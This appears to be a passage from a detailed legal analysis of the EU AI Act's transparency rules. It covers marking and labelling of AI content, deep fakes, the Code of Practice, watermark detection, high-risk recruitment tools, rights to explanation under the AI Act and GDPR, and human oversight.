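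Providers must also make AI-made content detectable, so a mark that nobody can read does not comply. People who may come across the content must have access to a means of detection that gives human-readable results. For this duty, the Commission treats "first exposure" as the moment when someone wants to check content and opens the detection tool. The mark therefore does not inform people who have no suspicions about a picture and never check it.

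The duty covers audio, images, video and text, including content that mixes human and AI work. The Commission leaves out several kinds of output:

- source code, including comments that are an integral part of it
- very short outputs, such as single words and image captions
- messages between machines that no person sees
- an agent's intermediate reasoning
- existing content that a system only selects, ranks or reproduces

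The assistant's advice to D is AI-generated text, so B must mark it. The assistant's summary of twenty customer reviews is also synthetic, but copying a review word for word does not make it synthetic.

Purely technical output that stays within the provider's and deployer's organisations can also go unmarked, if only a limited, predefined group of professionals is meant to see it and there are safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

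#### The four quality requirements

A provider's technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. It is effective if it can detect the provider's marks and let people distinguish that provider's AI content from other content. It is reliable if it does this accurately under normal conditions, and robust if it still does so after common alterations or a deliberate attack. It is interoperable if its marks and detectors work across different firms' systems, so that a journalist with a suspicious photograph does not have to try a separate tool for every image generator.

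These requirements apply only as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Feasibility does not depend on a particular provider's resources, so a start-up cannot be excused because its own engineers lack the skill. Providers do not have to use experimental techniques. The Guidelines set no minimum detection rate and do not list the alterations that a mark must survive, so providers have no fixed standard for testing whether a mark is "robust".

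B may rely on a watermark that firm A has built into the model, or buy one from a specialist, instead of developing its own. But B remains responsible for showing that the result complies.

#### Spell-checking, translation and paraphrase

Two exceptions cover light changes to existing content. One applies where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", and the other where it does not substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. Both require comparing the system's input with its output.

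Spell-checking needs no mark, and the Commission also exempts AI translation. Translation changes every word, so the exemption must depend on the meaning staying the same. A bad translation may well change the meaning, but the Commission seems to expect providers to treat all translations alike rather than judge each sentence.

It is harder to tell whether paraphrased text needs a mark. Minor stylistic polishing is exempt, but a rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning" is not. Elsewhere the Commission says that an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects meaning, style *or* intent. Suppose a customer drafts a complaint about leaking boots and asks a chatbot to make it firmer, and the chatbot changes the tone but not the facts or the demand for a refund. The letter seems to need a mark under the "or" wording but not the "and" wording, so a cautious provider would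 mark it.

General chatbots do all of these things, but the exceptions apply only to the minor changes. The provider must therefore either sort its outputs or mark all of them. Marking everything is simpler, but a detector would then attribute a letter to AI even if its author had only asked for help with commas. That would hurt the author and fit badly with the reliability requirement, which is about telling AI content apart from other content.

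The second exception refers to input from "the deployer", and a private person at home is not a deployer. Read literally, it would protect a law firm that has its own letter lightly edited but not a customer who does the same with a complaint. This gap probably matters little for corrections, because the Commission's examples do not make this distinction and the standard-editing exception does not contain this wording.

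### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions. A biometric categorisation system uses this data to assign people to groups, for example by age. Article 50(3) requires deployers of either system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, whether it works live or on recordings.

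The notice can be short and need not explain why the deployer uses the system, though data protection law may separately require that explanation. The Commission's examples are a pop-up before a computer game that infers players' emotions from their faces, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age group.

Both definitions depend on biometric data, which limits the duty considerably. A shop must tell D if its telephone assistant infers from the sound of D's voice that D is annoyed. But Article 50(3) probably does not apply if a chatbot infers the same thing from D's choice of words, even though the inference may be just as accurate and just as useful for sales.

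All lawful emotion recognition systems are also high-risk. Since August 2026, deployers have had to tell people when such a system is being used on them, but the high-risk duties for these systems start only in December 2027. Until then, people may know that a system is reading their emotions but lack most of the safeguards the Act requires for high-risk systems.

### Deep fakes

Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The definition applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone.

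The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented hiker praising C's boots would be a deep fake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. An invented witness can mislead people as much as an imitation of a real one, so this reading serves the rule's purpose. But it strains the ordinary meaning of "existing", and the Court of Justice could reject it.

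The Commission considers the foreseeable audience here, rather than the average observer it uses for chatbots. If that audience includes children or people with little knowledge of AI, it may be enough that the content would fool them. Deployers need only consider the audience they can foresee, so a company that shows a synthetic video of its chief executive in an internal newsletter does not have to plan for someone leaking it to the public.

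Product pictures will probably be the most common difficulty for retailers. If a retailer places a photograph of real boots in front of an AI-generated mountain, the picture is not a deep fake as long as it does not mislead customers about the boots. If the retailer's software also makes the leather look thicker than it is, the picture becomes a deep fake. Labelling it would not make it lawful, because consumer law prohibits misleading advertising even if the advertiser discloses the use of AI.

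People must be able to see or hear the deployer's label without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The label should appear when people first encounter the content. If viewers may join a video halfway through, a label at the beginning is not enough, and the deployer should repeat it later where possible.

A lighter rule applies to deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission gives the example of a film with a digitally de-aged actor. It interprets "evidently" strictly, and if a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies. A teleshopping-style advertisement with simulated customers using a product does not qualify for the lighter rule.

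Deployers do not have to label deep fakes they made before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages them to do so where the effort is proportionate.

### Text on matters of public interest

Deployers must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety and many other topics that merit public debate.

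The rule covers a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision and a weather service's AI-written storm warning. It does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user. A chatbot could therefore give a million people separate summaries of an election without publishing anything in the sense of the rule. The users would still know from the Article 50(1) notice that they were dealing with AI.

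Product descriptions are normally outside the rule too, unless they contain claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Shop C could leave "a light boot for summer paths" unlabelled. If AI also wrote that the boot's coating is harmless to rivers, C would have to label the text or have someone check it.

#### The exception for human review

A deployer can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance, and at least check the facts. Grammar corrections, quick approval, and checks by another AI system do not count as review. The public should also be able to find out easily who has editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

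If software rewrites an article for mobile readers after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. Newsrooms that automatically shorten or personalise approved articles would need a second review or a label.

Providers need not mark AI translations under Article 50(2), as explained above, but publishers may have to label them. The Commission uses a translated article that a human has reviewed as an example of the exception in Article 50(4), which implies that without the review, the publisher would have to label it. A newspaper that publishes automatic translations of its political coverage without human review may therefore have to label them.

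Deep fakes have no similar exception, so an editor who has carefully checked a synthetic video must still label it. The rule for text gives publishers a good reason to check facts, but readers cannot tell whether a journalist wrote an unlabelled article or only approved a model's output.

### The Code of Practice

Neither Article 50 nor the Guidelines specify exactly which marks providers should use. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content partly fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced. It has one section for providers and one for deployers, and covers only marking, detection and labelling, not chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

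The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the Code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones. The mandatory measures for providers include digitally signed metadata, which is stored with the file and records whether AI made or manipulated the content, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Fingerprinting and logging, which let a provider compare content with a record of its past outputs, are optional. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, to be the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata.

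According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Code recognises that no single marking technique can currently meet all four quality requirements, so it calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary. Bristows notes exceptions for free-form text and certain closed systems. Providers must also give users, journalists, researchers, authorities and others a way to detect content from their systems.

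Deployers who sign agree to label deep fakes and public-interest text, and may use a set of icons the EU has designed. To rely on the exception for human review, they must set up the review before publication and designate someone with editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 signed the deployer section, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Amazon, Apple and xAI are not on the list. The provider count slightly overstates coverage because firms that make only models or marking tools can also sign that section.

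A firm that has not signed the Code of Practice may still use the same technology as those that have. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple among the companies with which Google has worked on transparency across platforms. Google has its own watermark, SynthID, and also supports C2PA.

Firms must meet the duties whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, both judged the Code adequate in July, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has done what the Code requires, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine. The Commission warns that other firms will have to show that their own measures are adequate, and that different national authorities will assess this individually. The Guidelines suggest that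 these firms compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

### How well marks and labels work

The methods fail in different ways, so the Code combines them. Signed metadata can be precise, and the signature exposes tampering, but a screenshot produces a new file without the metadata. A watermark is part of the picture, so a screenshot copies it, though heavy editing may weaken it. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the content, so an editor has nothing to remove, but it works only if the provider keeps a record of its outputs and the content still resembles the original closely enough to match.

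Text is the most difficult content to mark because copying and pasting usually strips the metadata, so any lasting mark has to be in the choice of words. In one well-known method, the software uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token is picked, and makes the model slightly favour one half. A detector with the key counts how many of the text's tokens come from the favoured halves, which is about 50% for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

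Suppose the assistant writes 200 tokens and 130 come from the favoured half. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The observed count is 30 ÷ 7.1, or 4.2, standard deviations above chance, and fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would score so high. If someone paraphrases the answer so that only half of the tokens still follow the pattern, the expected count falls to 65 + 50 = 115, which is 2.1 standard deviations above chance. About one unmarked text in fifty would score that high, which is far too many false positives for a teacher or newspaper that checks thousands of texts.

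The mark is even harder to detect in short answers. If 13 of 20 tokens come from the favoured half, the proportion is the same as in the original answer, but about one in eight unmarked texts of that length would also have at least 13. This is probably part of why the Code treats free-form text differently.

A detector's positive result is much more informative than a negative one. A strong mark is good evidence that AI produced the content. A missing mark may mean that a person made the content, that someone edited the mark out, that the provider never added one, or that one of the exceptions applied.

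Labels avoid these technical problems, but their value depends on how people respond to them. The Guidelines assume that people make better-informed decisions when they know that content comes from AI, but cite no experiments to support this. A label shows the origin of a text, not its accuracy. Readers could be worse off if a label makes them distrust a correct AI-written storm warning. They may also stop noticing labels, as the Commission fears will happen with chatbot notices.

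If labels become common, people may also start to treat unlabelled content as authentic. That would be a mistake, because Article 50(4) does not require a label on a deep fake that a private person posts on social media, or on an AI-written article that an editor has checked.

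## What deployers and affected people must be told about high-risk systems

Article 50 does little for a job applicant whose CV an AI system ranks, because the applicant never interacts with the system. The applicant depends instead on the rules for high-risk systems. In the example used here, a vendor has built a CV-screening tool on firm A's general-purpose model. Under the high-risk rules, information passes from firm A to the vendor, then to the employer, and finally to the applicant, and the law lets each sender withhold some of it.

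### From the model's maker to the tool's vendor

Article 53(1)(b) requires A to prepare documentation for firms that want to build its model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. Makers of models that were already on the market when the duty began in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The documentation must give builders a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and must enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, adds a minimum list:

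- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system that can include it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, software versions and infrastructure needed for integration
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the maker curated it

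The vendor could use this to check whether A allows recruitment uses and how long a CV the model can read, but it would learn much less about whether the model treats applicants fairly. A must also have a fuller document ready for the AI Office and national authorities. Unlike Annex XII, Annex XI requires this document to cover A's main design choices, what A designed the model to optimise for, and A's methods for detecting biases in the training data.

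The vendor has a good argument that it needs the information on bias anyway. According to recital 9 of the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful biases, and A's documentation has to enable the vendor to comply. But Article 53(1)(b) also protects A's trade secrets, so the vendor will probably have to negotiate for the details in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

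A vendor that builds on an open model may receive no documentation. Article 53(2) exempts makers from providing it if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The vendor can still test such a model as much as it likes. Article 25(4) also calls for a written agreement with the maker, but this seems impractical for a model that anyone can download.

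#### Whether system instructions are part of the documentation

Neither annex mentions system instructions. The closest entry in Annex XII covers the technical means of integration. If A recommends particular system instructions for screening work, they might belong under that entry, but nothing in the list requires A to share the instructions it uses in its own chatbot.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models goes a little further. It was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Its transparency chapter contains a documentation form that follows the two annexes and has no field for the system prompt. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Makers who sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model that specifies how they intend the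 model to behave and includes the system prompt in that specification.

The AI Office should therefore see some system instructions for the most powerful models, but the Code does not require the maker to give them to vendors, employers or users. They are also only the maker's own instructions, so A's report would not include the vendor's page specifying what makes a good applicant or shop C's line about its own boots.

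### From the vendor to the employer

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. The table lists the minimum contents of these instructions under Article 13(3), with invented examples for a CV-screening tool.

| Required content | What the vendor might write |
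|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Company name and an address for queries |
| Intended purpose | Ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs |
| Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything foreseeable that may affect them | Finds 80% of suitable applicants; performs worse on scanned CVs |
| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Career breaks may lower scores and so disadvantage parents; do not use scores to set pay |
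| Features that help to explain the output, where applicable | Each score comes with a breakdown by criterion |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Results by sex and age group |
| Input specifications and relevant facts about training and test data, when appropriate | Accepts CVs in English and French; tested on applications from two countries |
| Help with interpreting the output, where applicable | A score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well |
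| Changes planned at the original conformity assessment, if any | Yearly retraining; adjustable weights within a stated range |
| Human oversight measures | How a recruiter can overrule a ranking |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Needs a monthly software update |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | Where the tool saves its records and what each entry means |

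Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but neither Article 13 nor Article 15 specifies which metric to use. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be right about the 180 unsuitable people, an accuracy of 90%. A tool that picked 40 people, including 16 of the suitable ones, would miss 4 suitable people and wrongly pick 24, an accuracy of 86%. The second tool is much more useful, but an employer would see this only if the instructions also gave the share of suitable applicants that each tool finds.

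That share can also hide differences between groups. If the second tool finds 9 of 10 suitable men and 7 of 10 suitable women, the overall figure is still 80%. The Act requires results for specific groups only "when appropriate", but they seem appropriate for any recruitment tool. The vendor also has to decide who counts as suitable. If it relies on past recruiters' choices, a high figure shows only that the tool agrees with those recruiters.

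An employer that wants to retrain the tool or change its weights can check the entry on planned changes to see whether the vendor planned for this, and so whether the employer risks legally becoming the provider. The "if any" in the article means that a vendor with no planned changes can leave the entry empty.

Under Article 26, the employer must take measures to use the tool according to the manual and must monitor it on that basis. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A vague manual therefore weakens the employer's duties as well as the vendor's.

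The public can also read the instructions for use for most Annex III systems. Annex VIII requires providers to upload them to an EU database, together with a basic description of the data the system uses and its operating logic. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. A rejected job applicant could look up the vendor's accuracy figures there, but would first need to know which tool the employer used, and the Act does not expressly require the employer to name it.

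### What vendors and authorities keep

The technical documentation under Article 11 is much more detailed than the manual. Annex IV requires the vendor to describe the system's general logic, main design choices and assumptions, what it optimises for, and the trade-offs made to comply. The file also covers the origin of the training data, signed test reports, potentially discriminatory impacts, and relevant changes over the system's life. Annex IV does not mention system instructions by name, but a vendor whose tool depends on a page of them could hardly describe the tool's logic without them. Smaller firms can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger ones.

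The vendor must keep this file for ten years and show it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. Independent assessment bodies also see the file when they check a system before sale, but vendors of recruitment tools do that check themselves. Unless an authority asks for the file, people outside the company might never read it. Article 11 gives neither the employer nor the applicant a right to see it.

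Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs, which are automatic records of events while the system runs. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer to monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It sets none for recruitment tools, so one vendor might record every CV and score while another records little more than errors and software versions.

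Vendors and employers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Authorities can request the vendor's logs, but the Act gives applicants no right to them. If an applicant first suspects discrimination eight months after a rejection, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the record of what the tool did.

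An employer that has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as the manual says must stop using it and inform the authority and the vendor or distributor. A vendor that discovers its tool breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform employers where applicable. None of these provisions requires anyone to notify applicants already rejected by the faulty tool.

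### Notice to workers and applicants

Employers have two duties to inform people. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, such as a tool that ranks employees for promotion. An outside applicant is not yet a worker and so relies on Article 26(11), which requires deployers of Annex III systems to inform people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

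The word "assists" makes this duty broad. It covers an employer whose system ranks candidates, even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the ranked list assists the recruiter.

It is less certain what the notice must contain. Article 26(11) requires only that people be told they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", and sets no deadline or form. Recital 93 recommends that the notice also state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. Recitals are not binding, so an employer could argue that a job advertisement need only include the sentence "We use AI to help assess applications." That would satisfy the wording of the article, but applicants who do not know about the right to an explanation are unlikely to use it.

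The article's present tense suggests that people should know about the system while it is being used on them. A notice that arrives with the rejection is too late for an applicant who would have sent a plain-text CV had they known that the tool reads scanned ones badly. An employer can easily put the notice on the application form instead. Member States may also adopt rules that are more favourable to workers (Article 2(11)), though these might not cover applicants.

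### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. The assessment describes how they will use the system, for how long and how often. It also identifies the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and sets out the oversight arrangements and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

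Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Most private employers do not have to. A city council that uses AI to screen job applicants must therefore do an assessment, but a supermarket chain need not, even if it screens a hundred times as many people. A private hospital that uses AI to recruit nurses may have to do one because it provides a public service, even though recruitment is not itself a public service. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

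The deployer sends the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, using the template on which the Commission is now consulting. Applicants do not receive the assessment, but public authorities must put a summary of the findings in the EU database, where an applicant to the city council could find it. The Omnibus lets deployers include parts of the data protection impact assessment they may already have done under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A supermarket may well have to carry out a data protection impact assessment too. Article 26(9) requires it to use the vendor's manual when doing so, but it does not have to publish the result.

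### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of how the AI system contributed to a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

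A rejected job applicant should usually meet the last two conditions. Losing the chance of a job is significant, and the final condition depends on what the applicant believes. An applicant who believes the tool penalised a career break for childcare does not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation.

The first condition is more likely to cause a dispute. Article 86 refers to a decision taken "on the basis of" the output, but recital 171 refers to one based *mainly* on it. An employer whose recruiter read every CV with the score beside it could cite the recital to refuse an explanation. The wider reading seems better because the word "mainly" is not in the binding text, and because an applicant cannot easily judge how much the score influenced the recruiter without that explanation.

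#### When the right begins

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It is in Chapter IX, and for high-risk systems the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties described above.

However, the right probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027. It covers only decisions that use a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", and the Omnibus postponed Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum also counts classification among the rules that start on the later date. If no recruitment tool is legally high-risk until then, employers have no duty under Article 86 to explain decisions that use one.

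An applicant rejected by an employer this winter could argue that Article 86 already applies. Annex III already lists recruitment tools, and the legislature could have postponed Article 86 but did not. The reasons given for the delay in recital 40 of the Omnibus, mainly missing standards and authorities, have little to do with explaining a decision. But the heading of Annex III refers to Article 6(2), and the employer would have to explain the decision without the manual that Article 13 will later require. A court would probably side with the employer, although none appears to have decided the point.

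If the employer uses an older tool that Article 111(2) exempts, the applicant may have no right to an explanation even after December 2027, because the exemption covers the whole Regulation, not just the vendor's duties.

### What data protection law already provides

Job applicants rejected by software alone can already rely on the GDPR, before the AI Act's duties apply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, and Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

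Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which would include an applicant's score. For automated decisions under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have considerably strengthened these provisions.

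#### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person would have had no effective way to find out the reasons, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

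The ruling helps applicants when an employer adds a person at the end of the hiring process. If a recruiter opens only the twenty highest-ranked applications, the score alone has eliminated everyone else. The case differs in that SCHUFA was a separate company, while an employer usually runs its screening tool itself. But the Court wanted to prevent organisations from avoiding Article 22 by dividing up the process, and that concern applies equally within one company.

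Article 86 gives a right against the deployer for a decision "taken by the deployer". If a recruitment agency runs the tool and an employer chooses from the agency's shortlist, the agency is the deployer but the employer takes the final decision, so a rejected applicant may have no right against either. The applicant could argue that leaving someone off the shortlist is already a decision by the agency. *SCHUFA*, in which the Court closed the same gap, supports that argument, but it interprets the GDPR and not the AI Act.

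#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the company had arrived at the score. It told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy to withhold the rest.

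An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

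The Court of Justice of the European Union based its standard on what a person can understand, so merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the judgment entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that an organisation may need to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

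The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. An organisation that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This would apply to the expert's list of scores if it contained other customers' data. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets, as Austrian law had done. Such disputes can be slow, and in CK's case the Court answered more than five years after she had won her first ruling.

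#### How the two rights fit together

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Those a deployer takes on the basis of output from an Annex III system |
| If a person genuinely decides | Usually no right to an explanation of the logic | The right can still apply |
| What the person learns | Which data the organisation used, and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
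| Right to contest the decision | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | None in Article 86 itself |
| In effect | Since 2018 | Probably from 2 December 2027 |

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide one. It is therefore mainly useful for decisions to which a person and an AI system both contributed substantially.

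Employers have a reason to describe their hiring process differently depending on who asks. To avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer would say that its recruiters decide for themselves. To avoid Article 86 of the AI Act, it would say that the score was not the basis of the decision. Both statements can be true only if the ranking had little influence, and the employer would then have to justify buying the tool.

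### What a rejected applicant would receive

Suppose that 200 people apply for a job in 2028 and the employer uses a tool that is not exempt. The application form carries a notice: "We use AI software to score and rank applications. You can ask us to explain how it affected our decision." The tool gives each application up to 40 points for experience, 40 for skills and 20 for qualifications. A recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring applications, the lowest of which has 71 points. One of the other applicants receives a rejection and asks why. A good answer might look like this in outline:

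| Part of the answer | What the employer would write | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | It scored all 200 applications. A recruiter read the top 20. Nobody read yours. | Article 86; GDPR Article 15 |
| Main elements of the decision | You scored 58: 16 for experience, 30 for skills and 12 for qualifications. The cut-off was 71. | Article 86; GDPR Article 15 |
| Data used | Your CV and application form. The software recorded two years of relevant experience. | GDPR Article 15 |
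| What would have changed the result | With six years of experience you would have scored 32 on that criterion and 74 in total, and a recruiter would have read your application. | GDPR Article 15, where appropriate |
| What you can do now | Ask for a person to review the decision, give your view and contest the result. | GDPR Article 22, if the employer relies on a contract or consent |
| Where to complain | The data protection authority or the market surveillance authority. | GDPR; Article 85 of the AI Act |

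The applicant can act on this answer. If they have six years of experience, the software must have misread the CV, perhaps because it missed a job in a second column. An answer like "We chose candidates who more closely matched our requirements" would have hidden the mistake.

An employer that tells a rejected applicant that nobody read their CV comes close to admitting that it made a decision based solely on automated processing, which is lawful only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The employer would have to show, for example, that it needed to reject 180 people automatically to hire one, which is doubtful when a recruiter could read 200 CVs in a few days. An honest explanation may therefore be evidence against the employer, and some employers will be tempted to give a vaguer one.

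The applicant would not automatically receive the tool's name, its error rates for different groups, the wording of its system instructions or the other applicants' scores. Withholding the other applicants' scores is reasonable, since they have privacy rights too. The missing error rates are a more serious gap, because an explanation of one score cannot show that the tool gives women lower scores on average. An applicant who suspects this would need the manual from the EU database or help from an authority.

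Whether the employer can write the fourth row depends on the tool. If the tool adds up points for each criterion, the calculation is easy. If a language model produces a single score, the employer can change one fact in the CV, rerun the tool and compare the results, preferably several times because the model may give the same CV different scores. Asking the model to explain its score is quicker but less reliable, because it can generate a plausible reason that has little to do with how it produced the score.

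Rerunning the tool helps explain the original score only if the tool hasn't changed. The GDPR normally gives the employer a month to answer a request, and Article 86 sets no deadline, so the vendor may have replaced the underlying model before the employer answers. The employer would then be using the new model to explain a score the old one produced, possibly without knowing it.

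## How human oversight is divided between provider and deployer

Human oversight is supposed to catch mistakes while a system is running, whereas an explanation reaches a rejected applicant only after the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use", and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. For recruitment tools, both duties start in December 2027.

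Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider that knows its CV-screening tool marks down parents should therefore not leave the bias in place and rely on recruiters to correct it.

### Oversight and other human checks

Several other checks also involve people, and it is easy to confuse them with oversight.

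| Check | What the person examines | When | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | How the system is working, and outputs that look wrong | While the system is in use | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Review of a single decision | One applicant's file | Before or after the decision | No general duty in the AI Act, but it can be an oversight measure |
| Audit | Logs, test reports and past results | Afterwards | Mainly the AI Act's rules on records and monitoring |
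| Human intervention | The case of a person who asks for it | After a solely automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 |

A recruiter who notices that a CV-screening tool rejects every CV laid out in two columns, and switches it off, is overseeing the system, whereas rereading one rejected CV is reviewing a single decision. Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every output.

Oversight and audit overlap slightly. The draft European standard on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, includes retrospective review among its categories of oversight measures. Including it makes sense if the review happens soon enough to reverse a decision or correct the system, but a yearly audit would be too late for most applicants.

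Data protection authorities require more than a token check for human intervention to be meaningful under Article 22 of the GDPR. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result. Article 14 of the AI Act instead places a design duty on the provider and gives job applicants no rights. An employer could use a tool that lets recruiters override any score, as Article 14 requires, and still breach Article 22 because nobody opens the lowest-ranked files.

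Adding a person does not take a recruitment tool out of the high-risk class. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Its only possible role is to help show that one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. The blog lists CV parsers, which typically copy facts from a CV into a form, among the systems covered by those exceptions.

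### The provider's part

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the vendor of a CV-screening tool might build in a two-day delay before rejections go out, and specify in the manual that a trained recruiter must read a sample of the rejected CVs. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

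In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), summarises this division by saying that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer implements them. This is slightly too simple, since a built-in delay works without any effort from the employer. Vendors have a financial reason to prefer measures they only specify, because the employer then pays for the staff time. The phrase "either one or both" seems to let a vendor rely entirely on such measures, provided that oversight is still effective. The draft standard would restrict this choice, with clauses on when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer and on how much risk may remain.

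Whichever kind the provider chooses, Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the vendor might supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A weekly chart of scores by language and CV format, with an alert when the averages shift |
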